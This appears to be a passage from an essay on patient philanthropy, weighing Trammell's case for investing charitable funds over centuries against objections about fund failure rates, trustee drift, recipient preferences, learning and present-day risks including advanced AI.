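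Suppose two funders start with equal sums and commit to their plans at the outset, with r = 5% and η = 1.5. One has no pure time preference, and the other discounts by 2% a year. Alone, the impatient funder would spend 3% of its fund in the first year. With a patient partner, it spends 4.7% that year and has nothing left after 34 years. Until then, each year of waiting increases the good the patient funder can do with a dollar by about 2%, which is the impatient funder's discount rate. The table shows results for cases where the patient funder starts with a smaller share.

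| Patient funder's share of the money at the start | Years before it gives anything | Good done by a dollar given then, relative to a dollar given today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 2 |
| 10% | 95 | 7 |
| 1% | 173 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 148 |

The smallest funder gains the most per dollar because it can wait the longest. A large fund soon has to pay for much of the cause itself, and its own spending then lowers the value of an extra dollar. A small fund takes centuries to reach that point, and its gain compounds in the meantime. Trammell shows that this relative gain has no upper limit as the patient funder's share of the money approaches zero. This share includes the money of all patient funders, so a small donor with many patient allies gains less. An earlier draft, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), also let the patient funder subsidise the other funder's future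 spending. There too, the patient funder often did best to invest everything until it was rich enough to determine the whole spending schedule.

These gains assume that the patient fund is safe. A hazard rate of 1% a year would halve the yearly gain in the example, and a rate of 2% would remove it.

In April 2020, Trammell estimated how long a real donor would have to wait, in reply to a question under Pablo's forum notice of the interview, *Phil Trammell* (2020). He guessed about fifty years for a narrow cause with one other funder, who has the same amount of money and ordinary impatience. For a donor who wants to increase human consumption in general, he guessed perhaps a thousand years, because almost everyone already spends money on that. Such a fund would have to grow into a large fraction of the world's wealth before its own spending mattered. He added that it would probably never get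 there, even though waiting still does the most good on average. At an annual hazard rate of 1%, about one fund in 23,000 would last a thousand years, so nearly all of the expected good comes from an outcome that almost certainly will not happen.

A patient fund may also start spending because other funders stop. Trammell helped develop the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which launched in 2021 with $1 million and a goal of $100 million. According to Inside Philanthropy, he expected it to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in funding.

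### How does this differ from Hanson's case?

Trammell credits Hanson as one of the few people to have discussed the idea of saving for centuries, but he rejects Hanson's conditions for doing it. Hanson thinks a positive return is enough if need stays as strong as it is today. Trammell instead requires interest rates to include pure time preference, which he says is neither necessary nor sufficient for rates to be positive.

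The Ramsey formula shows why. Suppose η = 1.5 and incomes grow by 2% a year. If investors are perfectly patient, the return r is 3%. This is positive and higher than growth, so it meets both Hanson's current condition and his older one. But the cost of welfare also rises by 3%, so a donor gains nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that incomes shrink by 2% a year and investors' pure time preference is 2%. The return is then −1%, but the cost of welfare falls by 3%, so waiting does more good even though the fund loses money.

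The two conditions agree in the case Hanson had in mind. If need never changes, ηg is zero and the whole return is pure time preference, so a positive return means investors are impatient. Trammell's version is more useful because it also works when incomes change. He noticed that Hanson's argument about people who save seemed similar to his own, but he could never work out how it supported the claim that donors need only a positive rate.

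It is less clear whether Trammell had the idea first. When a forum post called it new, Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that people had discussed it since before effective altruism began. He recalled debates from 2008 to 2012 about the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change that set pure time preference at 0.1% a year. Critics had objected that this rate would require a society to save 97.5% of its income. (The spending rule gives the same figure if r is 4% and η is 1, because the society would then spend a fortieth of its return.) Shulman said people had privately concluded that a patient donor should usually save, and he had cited the debate in a 2012 blog post.

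Trammell answered that the post made a different claim, that policy-makers who did not discount welfare would invest more. Such policy-makers might also redistribute more to the poor, so a donor with a fixed budget would still have to choose between making up for too little investment and too little redistribution. Another participant remembered Paul Christiano making the point about pure time preference at a weekend meeting in about 2014. So the idea was probably circulating before Trammell wrote, but nobody in the exchange produced an earlier published version of his argument. Shulman agreed that no comprehensive account had existed and praised Trammell's new contributions.

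### Would recipients rather have the money now?

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, quantifies an objection from one of Hanson's readers, that recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave $10 billion in cash to poor people now, the recipients could put it in a share fund earning 7% a year and together have $8.68 trillion in 2126, exactly what the donor could give them by waiting. Most would spend the money instead, but Bouchard takes that as a sign that spending is better for them. Bouchard also asks whether the world's poorest would want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for twenty years.

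Trammell replied in the comments that donors should serve the interests of recipients and of later generations, even if that means being "more patient than they [the recipients] prefer". His argument assumes that recipients have pure time preference, or care too little about their descendants, or both. Correcting for people's impatience about their own lives is harder to defend than saving for their descendants, because it overrules their choices about their own money. Grandchildren who are not yet born have no say in how much their grandparents save, and, as another commenter pointed out, money given to the grandparents reaches the grandchildren only after two generations have spent some of it.

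Bouchard also argues that saving a life may cost much more in the future. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves 1.82 million lives today. If the poorest countries are as rich in 2126 as the United States is now, saving a life there may cost $7.5 million, as Bouchard assumes it does in the United States today. The $8.68 trillion would then save only 1.16 million lives. Bouchard says the result depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow.

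Trammell did not dispute the figures. He said his argument allows that giving now may be better than giving in exactly 100 years, and implies only that some later date is probably better still, until patient donors provide a large share of the funding. Bouchard's numbers can illustrate this. The cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year over the century, slightly faster than the fund grows, but it cannot keep rising that fast once poor countries have caught up. If it rises by 5% a year after 2126, the fund would start to save more lives than giving now in about 2150. With a hazard rate of 1%, that wouldn't happen until about 2290, and then only on average, because most such funds would have failed by then.

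Trammell's model doesn't imply that the Against Malaria Foundation should stop handing out nets and invest its money for a century, which Bouchard also asks about. If everyone waited, nobody would fund the early years, and a dollar spent on them would do an enormous amount of good. Waiting does more good only while other people are spending faster than a patient donor would like. Bouchard's harder question is how anyone could tell whether current spending is above or below that rate. The model shows what to compare, but measuring it would require knowing how much good an extra dollar will do many decades from now.

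In a further reply, Bouchard predicted that governments would almost certainly outlaw patient foundations that grew very large. Trammell said he had tried to weigh such possibilities in his paper and thought they probably did not outweigh the point about patience, "but they might".

### Are people really impatient?

A commenter under the 2018 post asked why financial advisers never mention pure time preference, when they always ask clients how much risk they can tolerate. Trammell said his argument was most likely to fail because people might have no pure time preference. He cited the economists Gabaix and Laibson (2017), who argue that much apparent impatience may come from uncertainty about future payoffs. On balance he still thought people are impatient, and cited evidence from Clark and colleagues (2016) that impatience explains more of the differences in retirement saving than risk tolerance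 does. Advisers also ask how much money clients want by age 65, and the answers partly reflect impatience.

Risk raises a bigger doubt about the numbers. Another commenter observed that safe investments have sometimes gained and sometimes lost value after inflation, which suggests that investors earn little just for waiting. Baumann (2020) likewise points out that higher returns require risky assets such as shares, and that a cautious investor should value a risky return at less than its average. If most of a 7% return compensates for risk, little of it may come from investors' impatience. Trammell acknowledged in the interview that part of the return compensates for risk, but he set this aside and assumed a single low-risk rate. A donor who minds risk less than other investors may still gain from holding shares, but that is a different argument from the one about patience.

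Land prices are one indication of how people value the distant future. Trammell says that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so buyers pay only about 10% of the full price for everything after the lease would end. This implies a discount of about 2.3% a year beyond any growth in rents. That is close to Trammell's 2%, but buyers may be discounting for the risk of war, confiscation or changes in the law as well as from impatience.

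Even if investors are impatient, donors gain by waiting only if they should be less impatient than investors. The philosopher Harry Lloyd doubts that donors should always treat the near and distant future alike. His paper *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021) defends what he calls Robust Temporalism, the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save people. He admits that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this view, but argues that it is intuitively plausible.

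Trammell has said that if ethics turns out to include pure time preference, patient philanthropy is a bad idea. He concedes more than he needs to, because the conclusion depends on the size of the moral discount. If investors discount welfare by 2% a year and donors ought to discount it by 1%, half of the gain from waiting remains. The reason for discounting matters too. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines whether people may favour nearer generations because those generations are closer kin, and finds several limitations in the idea. For a donor choosing between poor strangers today and poor strangers in a century, kinship gives little reason to prefer either.

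## What besides interest bears on when to give?

A fund can earn good returns for centuries and still help nobody, because a government seizes it or its trustees turn it to other uses. Hanson addressed this danger only briefly in a post from about 2008, quoted in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* on the forum LessWrong. By his reckoning, money earning 2% a year for 12,000 years multiplies by a googol (10^100), even after allowing for odds of just 1/1000 that anybody is there to collect it. His arithmetic is correct. A dollar growing at 2% for 12,000 years becomes about 1.6 × 10^103 dollars, and a thousandth of that is still more than a googol. He argued that anyone who isn't eager to invest this way can hardly claim to care about distant people at all.

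The LessWrong author was nearly persuaded and promised to set aside money for people living 12,000 years from now unless somebody offered a good reply.

### Risk compounds too

One commenter objected that Hanson lets the money compound but deducts for failure only once. If the fund runs some risk of failure every year, that risk compounds too. The fund's chance of lasting 12,000 years is 30% if the annual risk is 0.01%, but about 4 in 10^53 if it is 1%. Hanson gave no reason for choosing a 1/1000 chance of survival, which is equivalent to an annual risk of 0.058%.

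The commenter thought that even a small yearly risk would cancel the growth, but it doesn't have to. With a hazard rate h, the average multiplier after t years is

[(1 + r)(1 − h)]^t

A fund grows on average if its yearly risk of being wiped out is below its return. One that earns 2% and runs a 1% risk still grows by almost 1% a year on average, which over 12,000 years multiplies it by about 10^51. Nobody could spend such a sum, and returns would level off long before a fund reached a googol (10^100), since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

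Gwern Branwen, the writer who had told Hanson about Franklin's imitators, argued that it is well above. He cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century. That implies a failure rate of about 4.5% a year, which would outweigh any real return below about 4.7%. At a 2% return, a dollar would be worth seven cents on average after a hundred years. The LessWrong author conceded the point.

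But the figure is probably too high for a charitable fund. Businesses fail because competitors take their customers, and a fund with shares in many companies also owns some of those competitors.

### Waqfs, monasteries and a miser's estate

Branwen's better evidence comes from charities that were meant to last. A waqf is an Islamic endowment, property that its owner has permanently dedicated to a purpose such as a school. Branwen reckons there must have been many tens of thousands of them, and that very few survive or saw their endowments grow. He knows of no survivors among the endowed temples and hospitals of the Greek and Roman world. Even in England, where property has been unusually safe, the Crown took the Catholic Church's land, which had been about a quarter of the country.

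Trammell replied in his 2020 draft that these closures were not independent. If one conquest closes every waqf in a region, we learn little more from counting them all than from counting one. If such conquests come at a rate of 0.5% a year, a waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Someone who saw a billion tiny waqfs close at once, and counted each closure separately, might conclude that the chance was below one in a billion.

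Branwen answered that correlation affects the margin of error, not the percentage that failed. That is true, but the margin of error is what matters here. Suppose the record amounts to ten regions with separate histories, and every waqf in all ten closed within a thousand years. A hazard of 0.5% would produce that result more than nine times in ten, a hazard of 0.1% about one time in a hundred, and Hanson's 0.058% about one time in 4,000. On these assumptions, the waqfs are strong evidence against Hanson's number and almost none against Trammell's.

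Trammell also suggested that the founders may not have meant their institutions to be permanent, but Branwen seems clearly right that they did. Medieval donors paid for masses to be said for their souls forever, and few of the institutions closed on a date their founder had set.

The later history of the waqfs fits Trammell's picture of losses that hit many funds at once. Several modern governments in Muslim countries regulated waqfs heavily or banned them, and some seized their property. A donor who fears this kind of loss gains more by holding the money in several countries than by splitting it among several funds in one country, which offers little protection.

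A fund can also survive for decades and still lose most of its value. Branwen's example is the estate of Wellington R. Burt, a Michigan lumber magnate. His heirs waited 92 years for it, according to the title of an article in Branwen's *‘perpetuities’ directory*. By Branwen's figures, the estate shrank from about $400 million to about $100 million after inflation, a loss of 1.5% a year. It shrank during a century of enormous American growth, with no scandal or seizure and only minor payouts and legal defeats. At a real return of 5%, it would have reached about $36 billion. The same directory lists an article on a 367-year-old Dutch water bond, owned by Yale, that still pays interest. Some financial claims therefore last for centuries, though bonds that stopped paying are less likely to be written about.

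### How high is the hazard?

Dickens collects much lower estimates than Branwen's. Trammell took what he called a cursory look at institutions of the past thousand years or so that were intended to last and had fairly well-defined values. He tentatively put their combined yearly risk of seizure and change of purpose at 0.5%. Nations disappear at about the same rate. Nationwide expropriation is rarer. Between 1900 and 2018 it happened in Russia and China, two of 23 major countries, which is about 0.05% a year when countries are weighted by the size of their markets. Hanson's 1/1000 therefore covers little besides the risk of expropriation in a communist revolution.

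| Danger | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting a century | Average multiplier at r = 2% | Average multiplier at r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide expropriation only | 0.05% | 95% | 6.9 | 125 |
| Trammell's guess for institutions built to last | 0.5% | 61% | 4.4 | 80 |
| Branwen's figure for organisations in general | 4.5% | 1% | 0.07 | 1.3 |

Nobody knows which row is right, and Carl Shulman pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that this uncertainty favours waiting. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hazard is 4.5% and a 10% chance that it is 0.5%. At the average hazard of 4.1%, a fund earning 5% would multiply about fourfold in 200 years. But averaging the outcomes instead of the hazards gives about 640-fold growth, nearly all of it from the one case in ten where the fund is safe. The further ahead a donor looks, the more the safest case dominates the average. The economist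 Martin Weitzman made the same point about uncertain discount rates. Shulman thought very safe futures were easy to describe, such as a stable world government or an automated legal system designed never to change.

Branwen replied that futures in which the risk rises sharply are even easier to describe. He added that anyone who counts only the favorable unlikely outcomes is setting up a Pascalian wager, in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff can justify almost anything. Shulman's mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the chance of the safe case, which nobody can measure. If that chance is one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the average falls from 640-fold to about eightfold. Bouchard refuses to rely on such numbers, and cites a forecasting exercise in which a small change in wording moved people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

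Trammell told Bouchard that his own argument is compatible with a significant risk of expropriation each year. This makes sense if all investors face the same risk, because they will demand a higher return to compensate for it. The strongest objections to a patient fund are therefore the risks that ordinary investors don't face.

A fund's size may also affect when it should give. Branwen argues that fortunes that grow too large become targets, as when Japan's Buddhist monasteries became military powers and the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed them. Trammell disputes that risk must rise with size. If it does, a small fund faces little risk at first, but the risk rises as the fund grows, and its trustees should spend once another year's risk outweighs another year's gain. This would also give a stopping point in the Keeler–Cretin paradox, in which waiting one more year always looks better.

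### Leaving the money to other people

Trustees pose another risk that ordinary investors mostly avoid. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, measured what happens to American private foundations when their last living donor dies. He matched their tax returns with a directory that recorded which donors were still alive. Because the timing of a death is fairly random, a sudden change just afterwards is probably due to the death.

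After the founders died, overhead (salaries and administration) rose by about 12%, and the share of assets paid out fell by about 7%. Within a few years, payouts were near the legal minimum of roughly 5% of investment assets a year. Galle concludes that unsupervised managers run a foundation for their own comfort and security. The rise in overhead supports his conclusion, but the fall in payouts is more ambiguous. A patient founder would have welcomed it, although these founders had chosen to pay out more while they were alive.

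The 5% minimum payout is a problem for patient donors, because a foundation that earns 5% after inflation and pays out 5% never grows. Donor-advised funds have no minimum, and Galle reports that roughly a fifth of the organisations that run them averaged a payout of zero in the years covered by the tax data. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the claim that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. American law, at least, is less strict than that suggests, since it sets no minimum for donor-advised funds and courts let charities accumulate income for a reasonable time.

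Overhead and payouts are easy to measure, but Galle thinks they are symptoms of a wider loss of control, which also affects the causes a foundation supports. Branwen mentions conservative critics who complain that liberals captured the Ford Foundation and others like it. He sees no good way to prevent this, because a loose charter lets later managers redirect the money, while a rigid one may keep them faithfully doing something that has become useless or harmful.

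Donors who keep the money under their own control avoid relying on trustees but run a greater risk, that of losing the will to give. Dickens estimates from surveys of effective altruists that about 10% a year drop out or stop keeping their pledges. In one person's circle of contacts, only 45% were still committed after five years. If the yearly rate stayed at 10%, a donor who planned to save for 40 years would have a 1.5% chance of still wanting to give. Even at a 5% return, the expected gift would be about a tenth of what the donor could give today.

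That calculation exaggerates the danger, because the least committed people leave first and those who remain are probably steadier. Wealthier donors also seem to drift less. Still, the risk of drift strengthens the case for MacAskill's remedy, the donor-advised fund.

### Waiting to know more

Donors may make better choices if they wait. Trammell's interview with Wiblin and colleagues presents access to future knowledge as one gain from waiting, and Christiano has argued that donors will know better in the future.

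Suppose one charity does three units of good per dollar and another does one, and the donor can't tell which is which. A dollar given today does two units of good on average. If the donor will learn which charity is better within ten years, waiting lets each dollar do three units, which is 50% more, on top of any interest. Unlike interest, this gain doesn't compound. Once the donor knows which charity is better, waiting longer adds to the gain only if there is something else to learn.

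The donor might also be able to pay for a study now. If a study costing a twentieth of the money could settle the question in a year, the donor would do 2.85 units of good per original dollar without waiting the other nine years, and everyone else choosing between the two charities could use the result. Dickens suggests that research on the discount rate might be among the best uses of effective altruists' money, since the rate determines how fast they should spend the rest. Donors can also rely on people who already know more. Or they can enter a donor lottery, in which many small donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it all goes, which makes careful study worth that person's time.

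Some knowledge requires waiting, because no study today can establish which poor countries will grow over the next 30 years, or whether a programme's benefits will last that long. But the donor has to be able to use that knowledge when it comes. Bouchard calls it ridiculous to carry out a hundred-year-old plan based on hundred-year-old estimates. A fund can avoid that by letting its trustees choose, but then it faces Branwen's problem with loose charters. Learning is therefore a stronger reason to wait ten or twenty years, when the donor can still make the choice, than to wait centuries.

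### Is the present unusual?

Hanson's case for waiting assumes that need stays steady, so a donor who thinks that need or danger is unusually great today has a reason to give now.

In 2019 MacAskill asked whether we are living at the most influential time in history, and he doubted it. He defined a time's influence as how much good a given amount of resources can do if someone spends them directly at that time instead of investing them. If humanity has a long future, only a tiny fraction of all the people who ever live can live at the most influential time, so we would need strong evidence to conclude that we are among them. Most donors in past centuries also knew too little to steer the distant future well, and later generations may think the same of us.

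The present may still be unusual. Branwen notes that nobody before 1945 had to fear thermonuclear war, and he expects the coming centuries to be riskier than the past. Extinction can also happen only once, and later generations can prevent it only if earlier ones have survived. The decisive period is therefore more likely to come early than it would be if it were drawn at random from all of history.

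But a donor only needs to compare the present with the times a fund could reach, not decide whether this is the most influential time ever. At a 5% return and Trammell's hazard of 0.5%, a dollar becomes 80 on average after a century, so giving now does more good only if a dollar today has more than 80 times the influence of a dollar then. The threshold falls to 4.4 at a 2% return with the same hazard, and to 1.3 at a 5% return with Branwen's hazard. Someone who expects low returns or frequent fund failures can therefore favour giving now without believing that a dollar has vastly more influence today than it will later.

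The estimates of extinction risk that Dickens cites, leaving aside some of the AI forecasts, run from 0.0013% to 0.26% a year. Even the highest would reduce the expected value of waiting a century to give by only about 23%. The risk matters much more if donors can reduce it, because preventing extinction protects everything that would have come afterwards. Shulman made a similar concession about Hanson's googol, that money spent now on making war or expropriation less likely could raise the chance that any long-term investment pays out.

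Dickens counts advanced AI separately in the discount rate. It might cause extinction, or it might make everyone so rich that money saved for charity has no use, and either outcome would defeat the purpose of waiting to give. In 2020 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043, which implies a chance of about 3% a year. A 50% chance within ten years would imply nearly 7%. These are upper limits on the discount, because money might still be able to solve problems after such a change. Bouchard likewise warned in December 2025 that new technology might end global poverty within the century and leave much less for a patient fund's money to accomplish.

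A donor who expects the critical moment within 20 years may still want to save, so that cash is ready for it. One who thinks the important decisions are centuries away may still want to spend now on better voting systems, less corruption or better education, which could take 50 years to show results. Such spending is a form of investment. A project that brought in ten times its cost for the same aims within 20 years would be earning about 12% a year, well above the return on shares. But the money or influence it creates has to end up with people who share the donor's aims and judge at least as well as the donor, and few projects can guarantee that.

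Emergencies are also part of Trammell's case for the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Bouchard sees no reason for a special fund, since donors can invest their own money until a crisis comes and existing foundations can redirect their grants. For ordinary donors, though, the evidence on commitment favors a fund. If individuals drift at anything like 10% a year and a well-designed institution at 0.5%, most of the money individuals are holding for a crisis 20 years away will be unavailable when it arrives.
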